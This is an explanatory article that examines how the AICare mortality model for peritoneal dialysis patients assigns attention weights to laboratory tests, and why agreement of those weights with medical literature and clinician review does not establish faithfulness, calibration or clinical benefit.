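# Checking the feature importances of a clinical deep-learning model against published medical literature and clinician review

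## What is being checked, and four meanings of "trustworthy"

Clinical prediction models estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease, or to suffer an event such as death within a set period. Many are regression formulas, which show how much each input adds to the estimate. Deep-learning models are neural networks with far more adjustable numbers than anyone can read through, and clinicians often distrust them for this reason. Some of these networks therefore also produce an importance weight for each feature, a number that indicates how much an input, such as a laboratory test or a blood pressure reading, counted toward the prediction. Researchers average these weights over patients who share a condition, compare the averages with medical publications, and ask clinicians whether they look right. If the match is good, they often call the model trustworthy. That word covers several claims,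 and the comparison is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

### The records and the patients

An electronic health record is the digital version of a patient's chart. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, a US government page, lists diagnoses, laboratory results, medications, vital signs and progress notes among the usual contents of such a record. An electronic medical record usually covers only one practice or provider, though many people use the two terms interchangeably. Both contain repeated measurements of a patient across visits, so a model can use the course of an illness as well as its latest state.

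Many of these measurements are biomarkers, quantities that indicate a patient's state. Examples include serum albumin, the main protein in blood plasma, and creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Laboratories print each result beside a reference range, the interval of values they consider normal. According to MedlinePlus' *How to Understand Your Lab Results*, these ranges are based on results from large groups of healthy people and can differ between laboratories and between groups such as children and adults. Some healthy people have results outside the range, and a result inside it doesn't rule out a health problem.

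The running example is AICare, a network built to predict at each clinic visit whether a patient on peritoneal dialysis would die within a year. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Mortality prediction with adaptive feature importance recalibration for peritoneal dialysis patients*. In peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure, a solution flows through a catheter into the belly, absorbs wastes and extra fluid across the abdominal lining, and drains out some hours later. The treatment also removes protein, according to *Peritoneal Dialysis* from NIDDK, the US kidney institute. This is one reason nephrologists watch albumin in these patients.

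The data came from one hospital and cover 656 patients and 13,091 visits between 2006 and 2018, about 20 visits per patient. The sixteen features that recur from visit to visit are thirteen laboratory tests, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, and body weight. Four more features describe the patient at the start, namely age, gender, height and diabetes status. Many values were missing, including a quarter of the albumin values and 41 per cent of the body weights. Ma and colleagues filled each gap with the patient's most recent earlier value.

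They labelled a visit high-risk if the patient died within the following year. They left out visits between one and two years before a death, and the final year of data for patients who were still alive, because they could not be sure how to label them. This gave 1,196 high-risk and 10,804 low-risk visits. The high-risk visits come from at most 261 people, the number who died, so they provide less evidence about dying patients than visits from 1,196 different people would. Leaving out the uncertain visits probably also makes the task easier than it is in a clinic, where nobody can identify those visits in advance.

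The averages for four of the features show what kind of population this is. The last column gives Ma and colleagues' comparison ranges for ordinary outpatients.

| Measurement | Mean at high-risk visits | Mean at low-risk visits | Reference range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serum albumin (g/L) | 33.8 | 37.9 | 40–55 |
| Creatinine (μmol/L) | 780 | 869 | 62–115 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 125 | 134 | 100–120 |
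| Diastolic blood pressure (mm Hg) | 70 | 79 | 60–80 |

Normal ranges are hard to use as a standard for checking a model of dialysis patients. Even at low-risk visits, mean albumin is below the normal range and mean creatinine is more than seven times the upper limit. Patients close to death had lower creatinine and blood pressure, although in most of medicine high values of both cause concern.

### How well AICare predicts

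Ma and colleagues tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained the network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once. The average AUROC was 0.816. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the AUROC as the chance that a model ranks a random individual with the outcome above a random individual without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AICare ranks visits, so its AUROC means that a visit in the last year of life got a higher risk score than a low-risk visit about four times in five.

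AICare's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was 0.472. Precision is the share of flagged visits that preceded a death, recall is the share of visits preceding a death that the model flags, and the curve plots one against the other as the flagging threshold changes. Van Calster and colleagues are sceptical of this measure because it has no clear interpretation and depends on how common the outcome is. One visit in ten was high-risk, so random guessing would score about 0.10. AICare scored far above that, and above the strongest rival network, which scored 0.422. Its lead of 0.05 over that network is smaller than the variation from fold to fold (a standard deviation of 0.075 for AICare), though the AICare paper reports it as statistically significant.

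All of this is internal validation, a test on patients from the same source as the training data. External validation would test the finished model in another place, period or setting. A second experiment, on 1,363 patients receiving haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood outside the body, is close to external validation but does not qualify. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that they trained the network afresh on the second hospital's records. Their AUROC of 0.743 shows that the design works on other data, but how the first hospital's model would perform at the second remains unknown.

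The earlier version also reports the AUROC by cause of death: 0.88 for cachexia (severe wasting), 0.82 for infection, 0.71 for cardiovascular disease and 0.55, barely better than chance, for cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke. Yet Ma and colleagues also use the weights to say which features indicate cerebrovascular death.

### Weights for one patient and for a group

At every visit, AICare gives each of the sixteen repeated measurements an attention weight, which the network computes and uses while predicting. In one published case, a woman died of a gastrointestinal disease. Her albumin received 53.9 per cent of the weight when it had fallen from 38 to 20.8 g/L, and 66.2 per cent at her last visit. Each of these figures describes one patient at one visit, and a clinician can compare it with that patient's chart.

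The comparison with medical literature mostly uses weights averaged over groups of patients. Ma and colleagues averaged the weights over all patients with the same cause of death to produce a condition profile, and found that albumin, diastolic blood pressure and chloride ranked highest for most causes. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) calls a reading of a single prediction local and a reading that pools attention weights across a dataset global. Medical publications usually report on groups, so it is natural to compare them with a global reading, whereas a clinician at the bedside needs a local one.

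### What the authors report about confirmation

In *ConCare*, a predecessor of AICare from largely the same team, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) predicted death from the same 656 patients' records and from a public intensive-care database. They wrote that all the medical findings they had extracted were "positively confirmed by experts and medical literature", but they gave only brief support for this. In their network, old values of albumin, sodium, body weight and systolic blood pressure kept their influence longer than old values of creatinine or potassium. They said this agreed with "medical commonsense" and with research linking the longer-lasting features to nutrition. They also averaged attention weights separately for patients who had died with and without diabetes, and found that glucose had more weight in the diabetic group. They called this common medical knowledge, which it is,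 so almost any competent model of these patients would pass that check.

The paper gives no further details about the experts, such as how many there were, what questions they were asked, or an agreement score. One author worked in a hospital's nephrology division, but the paper does not state whether the confirming experts were part of the team.

The 2023 AICare paper repeats the claim in nearly the same words, describing the model's medical knowledge as "positively confirmed by human medical experts and related medical literature". It documents the literature half of this claim in enough detail for a reader to check and dispute. Ma and colleagues cite studies of dialysis patients for each of albumin, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, creatinine and haemoglobin. They also compare all sixteen features with the ordinary reference ranges in a table. They mark seven as agreeing, three as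 partly overlapping and four as disagreeing, and give no verdict on the other two.

The evidence from expert review is as thin as in the earlier paper. Experienced nephrologists tried the system and suggested that it could help identify at-risk patients early enough to treat them. That is an opinion about usefulness, and the paper again doesn't report how many physicians took part, what they were asked or how much they agreed. The authors left a blinded evaluation with dozens of practitioners to future work, though they had already built a prototype questionnaire for it. The two papers are also not independent confirmations, because they share patients, several authors and a general design.

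### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls AICare trustworthy might mean that its predictions hold for new patients, that its feature-importance weights describe what the model uses, that what the model uses is medically sound, or that acting on its output helps patients. Each of these can be true while another is false, and each needs separate evidence.

Whether predictions hold for new patients can be checked by comparing them with what later happened, without explaining the model. For AICare, there is good evidence within one hospital but none beyond it. AUROC and AUPRC also measure only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave both scores unchanged, though every high-risk patient would now appear safe. A clinician who reads "30 per cent" also needs the model to be calibrated, which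 means that about 30 in 100 such patients have the outcome.

The claim that the weights describe what the model uses is a claim about their faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. They write about language-processing models, but their distinctions also apply to medicine. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. For a clinical model, plausibility is how well a weight fits what people with medical knowledge expect. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an interpretation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

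Asking clinicians about the weights therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because if they already understood the model they would not need the interpretation. They do not exempt models with built-in explanations, such as AICare's weights, from testing. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that sound right but had no part in producing it.

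Medical soundness is a separate matter, because even a perfectly faithful explanation can reveal a bad model. Rizzo and colleagues recall a well-known image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow in the background. Faithful weights would have been high for the snow. The snow is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. Comparing the weights with the medical literature is meant to catch shortcuts in clinical models, but it tests the model only through the weights. If the weights are unfaithful, the literature may confirm a pattern that the model does not rely on.

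The remaining question is whether using the model helps patients. A sound predictor can be a poor treatment target, and creatinine is an example. Ma and colleagues use AICare's weights to derive a rough recommendation to keep creatinine at or slightly above 900 μmol/L in most peritoneal dialysis patients, and they cite research that treats low creatinine as a sign of low muscle mass and poor nutrition. Low creatinine therefore makes sense as a warning sign, but a patient could also raise it by dialysing less, which would leave them worse off. They call their observations preliminary, advise against immediate use in practice, and say that prospective trials are needed to show that accurate predictions improve care.

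Tests with clinicians do not settle this either. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a later version of AICare with 16 clinicians, which measured their work on past cases, not later patient outcomes. Even a clear gain in users' performance would not show that the explanations were faithful, as a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. A text classifier highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its decision.

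## How a neural network assigns a weight to each laboratory test

AICare's weights, unlike the highlights in that example, are part of the risk calculation, so changing them would usually change the predicted risk. The formulas, which Ma and colleagues give in the earlier version of the AICare paper, show what a weight can and cannot represent.

### From a series of results to a risk

AICare starts with sixteen series of numbers, one for each repeated measurement, such as all of a patient's albumin results in order of date. Each series goes through its own encoder, a small network that turns a series of any length into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The encoders are gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process one value at a time and update a running summary after each. Learned gates control how much of the old summary survives an update. Every measurement has two GRUs, one running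 from the oldest value to the newest and one in reverse, and AICare adds their final summaries:

fₙ = final forward summary + final backward summary, for n = 1, …, 16

Each encoder handles only one measurement, so at this point the albumin vector contains only albumin results. The network simply multiplies the four baseline features (age, gender, height and diabetes status) by a matrix of learned numbers to get a single vector, f₀.

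Next, AICare averages all seventeen vectors into a rough summary of the patient, m. It multiplies this by another learned matrix, A, to get a vector called the query:

m = (f₀ + f₁ + … + f₁₆) / 17

q = A·m

Each of the sixteen measurements also gets a vector called a key, kₙ = Bₙ·fₙ, where Bₙ is a learned matrix for that measurement alone. The score of a measurement is the dot product of the query and its key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

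zₙ = q·kₙ

If the query is (1, 2) and the keys for albumin, creatinine and potassium are (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0.3, −0.1), the scores are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1. Real vectors are much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. Training adjusts the matrices and the rest of the network so that the predicted risks fit the recorded deaths as well as possible, without any instructions about which tests should score high.

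A normalising function then turns the scores into weights α₁, …, α₁₆ that sum to one. The network adds up the sixteen vectors in proportion to their weights, places the baseline vector beside the result, and converts the whole into a risk between 0 and 1:

s = [α₁f₁ + … + α₁₆f₁₆, f₀]

risk = sigmoid(w·s)

Here w is another list of learned numbers, and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

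The query comes from an average over all seventeen features, so each score is the average of the matches between the measurement's key and each feature's vector. The same albumin history can therefore get a high weight in one patient and a low weight in another whose other results differ. Ma and colleagues wanted this because doctors also consider the rest of the chart when they interpret a test.

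Each weight applies to the whole history of a test, which limits how precisely it can be interpreted. Ma and colleagues describe a man who died of prostate cancer and multiple organ failure. His haemoglobin fell from 130 to 61 g/L and his diastolic pressure from 79 to 52 mm Hg, and the model gave these two features 31.0 and 19.8 per cent of the weight. Ma and colleagues attribute these weights to both the abnormal values and the decline. Readers can't tell from the weights how much each contributed, because the encoder has already merged level and trend into one vector. The weights also don't show whether the latest value is recent, since the encoder receives an earlier result wherever a value is missing.

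In the final sum, Ma and colleagues mark the vectors with an asterisk that they do not define. In their paper on ConCare, AICare's predecessor, an asterisk marks vectors that have been through self-attention, a step that mixes information from all the other features into each one. If it means the same in AICare, albumin's weight multiplies a vector that also carries information from other features. In the later version that clinicians tested, Zhu and colleagues describe a self-attention stage between the separate encoders and the final weights, so the weight labelled "albumin" does apply to a vector that also carries information from other tests.

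### Softmax and sparsemax

Ma and colleagues used two different normalising functions. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

αₙ = exp(zₙ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₆))

For scores of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, the exponentials are 4.48, 2.72 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, 8.31, gives weights of 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. An exponential is never zero, so softmax gives every test some weight, however low its score.

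Sparsemax subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets anything negative to zero:

αₙ = max(zₙ − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one

In the example, the threshold τ is 0.75, which leaves a weight of 0.75 for albumin and 0.25 for creatinine. Potassium's score is below the threshold, so its weight is 0. If the top score exceeds the next by 1 or more, sparsemax gives the top test all the weight.

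PyHealth, an open-source library of health-prediction models, includes an implementation of AdaCare, a related network from Ma's group. Users can set the implementation's normalising function to softmax, sparsemax or sigmoid. The sigmoid treats each score separately, so its weights need not sum to one.

| Test | Score | Sigmoid | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
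| Creatinine | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Potassium | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0 |

The tests are in the same order in each column, but potassium looks like a substantial factor under the sigmoid and irrelevant under sparsemax, even though its score is the same.

In the earlier version of the AICare paper, Ma and colleagues state that they used softmax to obtain the prediction results and sparsemax to extract the medical findings. They explain that sparsemax makes the most important features stand out but gives slightly weaker predictions, because it suppresses too much information from the rest. The main text of the published article mentions neither function, but it repeats the same weights, down to the decimal in the individual cases, so Ma and colleagues probably did not recompute them with another function. The size of some weights also suggests sparsemax. Ma and colleagues report that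 albumin above 40 g/L often receives between 50 and 100 per cent of the weight. For softmax to give one of sixteen tests 99.5 per cent, that test's score would have to be about 8 higher than the other fifteen, if those were all equal. With sparsemax, a score only 1 higher is enough to give it 100 per cent.

If the split still holds for the published results, the AUROC of 0.816 comes from one form of the network and the medical findings come from another, which uses sparsemax. Ma and colleagues do not say whether they trained a second network with sparsemax or switched the function in a finished one, and they give no separate accuracy figure for the sparsemax form. The loss of accuracy may well be small, as they suggest, but a reader who used the weights to explain the predictions behind the 0.816 would still be combining results from two forms of the network.

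Sparsemax also makes low weights look more conclusive than they are. Systolic blood pressure above 130 mm Hg gets less than 1 per cent of the weight, and Ma and colleagues conclude that it does not affect the network's representation of the patient's health. A softmax network might have given the same readings several per cent. Even a weight of exactly zero would not justify the conclusion, because blood pressure is still included in the average m, which affects the weights of the other fifteen measurements.

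### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight is never negative, so it does not show whether a test result raised or lowered the predicted risk. Albumin gets more than half of the weight when it is below 23 g/L, where the predicted risk is mostly high, and again in many patients above 40 g/L, where the predicted risk is low, so a weight of 60 per cent could belong to either kind of patient. Ma and colleagues infer the direction by colouring each visit in their plots according to its predicted risk. This works for a dominant test like albumin but is less reliable for a minor one, because the colour reflects the whole prediction, which other tests may have determined.

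The size of a weight is not the size of a contribution either. Zhu and colleagues define a feature's importance as its contribution to the final prediction, scaled between 0 and 1, but the formulas of the 2023 model don't support this reading. If u and v are the parts of w that apply to the tests and to the baseline vector, the number that goes into the sigmoid is

x = α₁(u·f₁) + … + α₁₆(u·f₁₆) + v·f₀

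Each test's contribution is its weight multiplied by a second number, u·fₙ, which can be positive or negative. The published displays omit this second number. With the softmax weights from the example, second numbers of −0.2 for albumin, 1.5 for creatinine and 3.0 for potassium would give contributions of −0.11, 0.50 and 0.39. Albumin would have the smallest effect despite having the largest weight, and it would slightly lower the risk while the other two tests raised it.

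Weights are also relative, because they sum to one at every visit, even when none of the tests is informative. If potassium's score rose from 0.1 to 1.5 and the other two scores stayed the same, albumin's softmax weight would drop from 0.54 to 0.38. An even split is a useful baseline for reading the published figures, and it would give each of the sixteen measurements in the 2023 model 6.25 per cent. Creatinine above 900 μmol/L often gets about 5 per cent in that model, a little less than an even share. The nephrology models in the 2026 study have 33 repeated features at one hospital and 66 at the other, so an even share is 3.0 or 1.5 per cent. A weight of 5 per cent would be more than three times the even share in the 66-feature model.

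### Why age cannot appear in the heatmap

The baseline features have no key or score, and therefore no weight. Age, one of these features, can still affect AICare's prediction in two ways. It is part of the vector f₀, which goes directly into the final calculation, and of the average m, which shapes the query and so the weights of all the tests. Neither effect is recorded as a weight for age, so Ma and colleagues' heatmap of average weights by cause of death would have no column for age even if it were the most important feature.

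Age probably matters. In AICare's data, 10 of the 96 patients aged 16 to 40 died, compared with 33 of the 44 aged 80 or older. Death was also more common among patients with diabetes, another baseline feature, at 49 per cent compared with 34 per cent of those without it.

Models that include age alongside the laboratory tests tend to rank it near the top. Zhou, You and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of premature all-cause mortality in patients receiving peritoneal dialysis*, trained networks on records from the start of dialysis for 859 patients, 82 of whom died. Their best-performing design for follow-up data ranked age, diastolic blood pressure and LDL cholesterol highest. Noh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of the Mortality Risk in Peritoneal Dialysis Patients*, followed 1,730 Korean patients and built decision trees, which sort patients by a sequence of yes-or-no questions.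 The first question was about a comorbidity index, a score for the number and severity of a patient's other diseases, and age came soon after. Patients over 70.5 years old with an index of 5 or more had 4.6 times the average hazard of death. Those with an index of 2 or less had about a tenth of the average hazard, whatever their other results. AICare's twenty features did not include a comorbidity index.

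This evidence does not refute albumin's high rank in AICare. Zhou and colleagues also fitted regression models to the same patients at three points in time. After adjustment for the other features, albumin at the start of dialysis was not a significant predictor of death (p = 0.2), but albumin six and twelve months later was (p = 0.003 and 0.001). Age was significant at all three points. AICare receives new albumin results throughout treatment, including these more informative later values. Its heatmap supports the claim that albumin ranks first among sixteen repeated measurements. It does not support Ma and colleagues' broader claim that albumin is the most indicative feature for predicting one-year mortality, because their weights cannot be used to compare albumin with age.

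Age can receive an attention weight if the model's designers allow it. In the 2026 version, Zhu and colleagues list the patient's age at each visit among the repeated features, along with time on dialysis and counts of several kinds of complication, so each can receive a weight. To learn how much the 2023 model depends on age, someone would have to probe the trained network from outside.

### Computing importance after training

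Post hoc attribution assigns a weight to each laboratory test by changing the inputs of a trained model and recording how the output changes, so it works for any feature, including those without an attention weight. Three such methods are permutation importance, SHAP and the relative contribution used in a model called DeepBiomarker, and each measures something different.

Zhou and colleagues used permutation importance, which they define as the drop in a model's score when the values of one feature are randomly shuffled among patients:

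importance of feature j = score on the original data − average score after shuffling feature j

Suppose a model gives risks of 0.8 and 0.6 to two patients who died, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two who survived. Every patient who died ranks above every survivor, so the AUROC is 1. Shuffling the albumin values changes the risks to 0.4 and 0.6 for those who died and 0.5 and 0.2 for the survivors. Three of the four pairs of a patient who died and a survivor are still in the right order, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. The importance of albumin is the drop of 0.25. In practice, one repeats the shuffling many times and averages the drops.

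The result shows how much the model's accuracy on a particular set of patients depends on a feature. It applies to the whole set, so it cannot explain one person's prediction, and it doesn't show whether high values raise or lower the risk. Some features in the simpler of Zhou and colleagues' two network designs had negative importance, meaning the network did better when their values were shuffled. Tests that overlap can look unimportant even if the model uses them. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) carry nearly the same information, so a model that uses both may lose little accuracy when either is shuffled.

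SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides a single prediction among the features. It borrows a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when the features in a set S have the patient's own values and the rest have values taken from a comparison group. The SHAP value of feature i is its average effect when it joins the others, over every order in which the features could be added:

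φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and N is the total number of features. Suppose the model uses only albumin and age, and the average risk in the comparison group is 10 per cent. The risk becomes 25 per cent with the patient's albumin, 20 per cent with the patient's age and 45 per cent with both. Albumin adds 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 20 points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 15 points. The two values add up to 35 points, the difference between the average risk and this patient's risk.

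SHAP measures how each feature moved a patient's prediction away from the average. Its values have a sign and are in units of the prediction, and age gets one like any other input. SHAP produces a separate set of values for every patient. Ma and colleagues dismiss both SHAP and permutation importance as too coarse to understand at the level of a patient, but that criticism is fair only for permutation importance. One drawback of SHAP is that twenty features form more than a million sets, so software usually has to approximate the sum. Another is that the values depend on the comparison group. An albumin of 38 g/L is typical of the low-risk visits in AICare's data and would get a SHAP value near zero compared with those visits, but the same result could count as a warning sign compared with healthy outpatients.

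The relative contribution compares two groups of patients. Miranda, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *DeepBiomarker*, predicted suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and suicide deaths within three months in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Their inputs were a year of diagnoses, medications and abnormal laboratory results. They estimated how much each input contributed to each patient's prediction by perturbing it, though they describe the perturbation itself only by reference to earlier work. They then took a ratio:

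relative contribution = average contribution in patients with the event / average contribution in patients without it

The reported ratio for glucose is 1.45, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.38 to 1.51. An abnormal glucose result would give this ratio if it contributed 0.029 on average in the first group and 0.020 in the second. Ratios above 1 are interpreted as signs of risk and ratios below 1 as protective.

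The ratio shows whether a feature contributes more in one group than in the other, not how much it contributes. Mean platelet volume, the average size of the cells that help blood clot, has a ratio of 3.84. It would have the same ratio if its contributions were 0.00384 and 0.001, far below those in the glucose example. Miranda and colleagues also add up the contributions of repeated results within a patient, so the ratio partly reflects how often clinicians ordered a test and found it abnormal.

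Miranda and colleagues' calcium results show that the labels can be fragile. Ionised calcium, the blood calcium not bound to other substances, appears twice in the list because the records keep results from i-STAT, a portable analyser, under a separate name. The first entry has a ratio of 0.498, which counts as protective, and the i-STAT entry has a ratio of 1.66, which counts as a risk. They suggest that this is because low values made up 64 per cent of the abnormal results in the first entry and 74 per cent in the second. That difference is modest for explaining opposite labels, and the first entry is based on only 136 abnormal results.

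The researchers also retrained their networks without any laboratory tests to measure what the tests add to the rest of the record. Across five network designs, the AUROC fell only from about 0.93 to about 0.91, even though the relative contributions had marked 28 laboratory tests as important, with very small p-values.

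## Averaging the weights by patient condition

A condition profile, like the relative contribution in DeepBiomarker, averages over a group of patients. There are several ways to take this average, and they can rank different tests highest.

### Choosing what to average

Suppose N patients share a condition. Patient i made Tᵢ visits, and αₙᵢₜ is the weight of feature n at that patient's visit t. A researcher can pool all the visits:

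visit average = Σᵢ Σₜ αₙᵢₜ / Σᵢ Tᵢ

or average each patient's visits and then average the patients:

patient average = (1/N) Σᵢ [ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ αₙᵢₜ ]

For example, a group might have two patients, one with 40 visits and an albumin weight of 0.50 at each, and the other with 10 visits and a weight of 0.10 at each. The visit average, which describes a typical visit, is (40 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.10) / 50 = 0.42. The patient average, which describes a typical patient, is (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30.

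Kahan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Re-randomisation trials in multi-episode settings*, discuss the same choice for clinical trials that patients can re-enter each time an illness returns. The two averages of a treatment's effect differ when patients with many episodes respond differently from patients with few. A similar difference is likely in AICare's data, because patients made between 1 and 69 visits, depending on how long they lived and how often they came, both of which are related to health. Ma and colleagues write that they calculated "the average importance of each feature for patients", which fits either formula.

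The average also depends on which visits are included. Ma and colleagues describe a man whose predicted risk peaked three times during more than nine years of dialysis. Albumin had the largest weight at the peak in 2011 (33.8 per cent), systolic blood pressure in 2014 (28.1 per cent) and haemoglobin in September 2015 (26.1 per cent). He died of gastrointestinal bleeding two months later. An average over all his visits would mix these peaks with the lower-risk years between them. An average over his last few months would emphasise haemoglobin, which falls when a patient bleeds. If the patients who died had about 20 visits each, like the cohort as a whole, less than a quarter of their visits fell in the last year of life, so a profile based on all visits would mostly describe them more than a year before death.

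One solution is to keep the time points apart. In *Predicting mortality dynamics in cancer patients*, researchers built a separate model for each time point before death and averaged each feature's SHAP values across patients at each one. This gives each feature a curve of importance over time instead of a single number. They also divided the values at each time point by the largest SHAP value from that model, so the curves show how the features compare with one another but not whether the features as a whole became more informative as death approached.

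The average weights for each condition can be reported as raw values or as differences from the cohort mean. Raw weights mainly show what the model relies on for all patients. Suppose albumin has an average weight of 0.35 in patients who died of gastrointestinal disease and 0.33 in the whole cohort, while haemoglobin has 0.12 and 0.05. Albumin has the higher raw weight, but haemoglobin is more distinctive of the condition because its weight is 0.07 above the cohort mean, compared with 0.02 for albumin.

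Post hoc attributions can be negative, so researchers must also decide how to handle the signs. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model for each type of cancer and summed the signed SHAP values across the test set. They ranked the features by these sums in each of five cross-validation folds and then averaged the ranks. A feature that raises the predicted risk for some patients and lowers it for others can end up with a sum near zero. Park and colleagues wanted this because they suspected that features with an inconsistent direction were unreliable. Their features recorded only whether a patient had a given condition, so signed sums suited them better than they would suit a measurement such as albumin. Low albumin raises the predicted risk and high albumin lowers it, so the two effects could cancel out even if the model relied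 on albumin more than on any other feature. Averaging absolute values avoids this. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* describes SHAP profiles for patients grouped by their other illnesses, with absolute values for the size of a feature's effect and signed values for its direction.

Park and colleagues' breast cancer ranking shows that a profile can reveal problems in the data. One of the top features was "acquired absence of breast", even in predictions made three years before the recorded diagnosis. Some patients had probably had cancer before their records first showed it. Park and colleagues concluded that researchers need to validate diagnoses and their dates when taken from structured records.

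### AICare's heatmap by cause of death

Ma and colleagues present their profiles as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger average weights. For each cause of death, the table lists the measurements they highlight, the number of patients, and the model's AUROC.

| Cause of death | Patients | AUROC | Measurements singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebrovascular disease | 74 | 0.55 | Albumin, diastolic pressure, phosphorus |
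| Infection | 33 | 0.82 | Chloride |
| Cancer | 23 | 0.76 | Diastolic and systolic pressure, haemoglobin, potassium, phosphorus |
| Cardiovascular disease | 21 | 0.71 | Creatinine, phosphorus |
| Peritonitis (inflammation of the abdominal lining) | 21 | 0.74 | Urea, body weight, potassium, albumin, diastolic and systolic pressure, phosphorus |
| Gastrointestinal disease | 17 | 0.73 | Albumin, haemoglobin, creatinine |
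| Peripheral vascular disease | 13 | 0.82 | Albumin, urea |
| Cachexia | 9 | 0.88 | Diastolic pressure, chloride, sodium, potassium, body weight |
| Other causes | 50 | 0.80 | None |

Albumin and diastolic pressure also had high weights in the 395 patients who survived.

Ma and colleagues grouped the network's weights afterwards by the cause of death in each patient's record. The network itself did not learn to distinguish these causes. At a clinic visit, nobody knows which row of the heatmap a patient will belong to. A clinician also cannot infer the likely cause from the weights, because albumin has a high weight for most causes and for survivors.

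A single cause of death can also be a crude label. One woman in the data had a sudden heart attack and died after dialysis fluid leaked inside her abdomen and made her dialysis inadequate. At her last visits, the highest weights were on potassium and carbon dioxide combining power, a measure that falls when acid builds up in the blood. Ma and colleagues do not single out carbon dioxide combining power for any cause of death, so the average hides its high weight in her case, whichever cause she is grouped under.

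The row for cerebrovascular disease is the hardest to accept. It covers 28 per cent of the deaths, more than any other row, and Ma and colleagues name albumin as an especially strong indicator of them. Yet with an AUROC of 0.55, the model was barely better than chance at predicting when these patients were close to death. Ma and colleagues suggest that strokes often come without warning, and propose more frequent visits and extra tests such as electrocardiograms. Their explanation is plausible, but it also means that albumin gave little warning of these deaths, regardless of its weight.

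The high weight may even have come from patients whose normal albumin lowered their predicted risk before they died. A patient with an albumin of 42 g/L would typically get a high albumin weight and a low predicted risk. If that patient then died of a stroke, the high weight would still count toward albumin's average for cerebrovascular deaths. Ma and colleagues could check for this by reporting the average albumin value and predicted risk beside each cell.

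The model's AUROC of 0.88 for cachexia makes its weights for that condition more worth interpreting, but they are averaged over only nine patients. If potassium's average weight varied between patients with a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95 per cent interval for the mean of nine patients would extend almost 0.05 to either side, which is not much less than an even share of the weight (0.0625). For the 74 patients with cerebrovascular disease, it would extend only 0.014. The small number of patients also makes the AUROC for cachexia uncertain.

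The number of cells adds to the problem, since nine causes of death and sixteen measurements make 144. If the cause of death had nothing to do with the weights, testing each cell at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce about seven apparent findings. Ma and colleagues name around 25 combinations of cause and measurement and offer medical explanations for many of them. Some of these combinations probably reflect real differences, but the heatmap alone cannot show which.

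### Weights plotted against test values

A condition profile leaves out the test results themselves. Ma and colleagues use a second kind of average that keeps them. They plot each test's weight against its value, with one dot per visit, and fit a curve to the average weight:

cₙ(x) = average of αₙᵢₜ over all visits at which test n has a value near x

The turning point is the value at which this curve stops falling and levels off or starts to rise. The albumin curve is V-shaped. The average weight is high at very low values, falls to its lowest point at 32 g/L and rises again above that. Diastolic pressure and chloride have similar curves, with turning points at 70 mm Hg and 96 mmol/L.

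The curve for systolic pressure is L-shaped. The weight is above 50 per cent for readings below 60 mm Hg, falls as the pressure rises, and is close to zero at 130 mm Hg and above. Eleven other measurements have L-shaped curves, including creatinine, potassium and haemoglobin. For two of the eleven, glucose and C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), low values are associated with low predicted risk, so Ma and colleagues treat the turning point as an upper limit instead of a lower one. They found no clear pattern for white blood cell count, which had a weight below 1 per cent in most patients.

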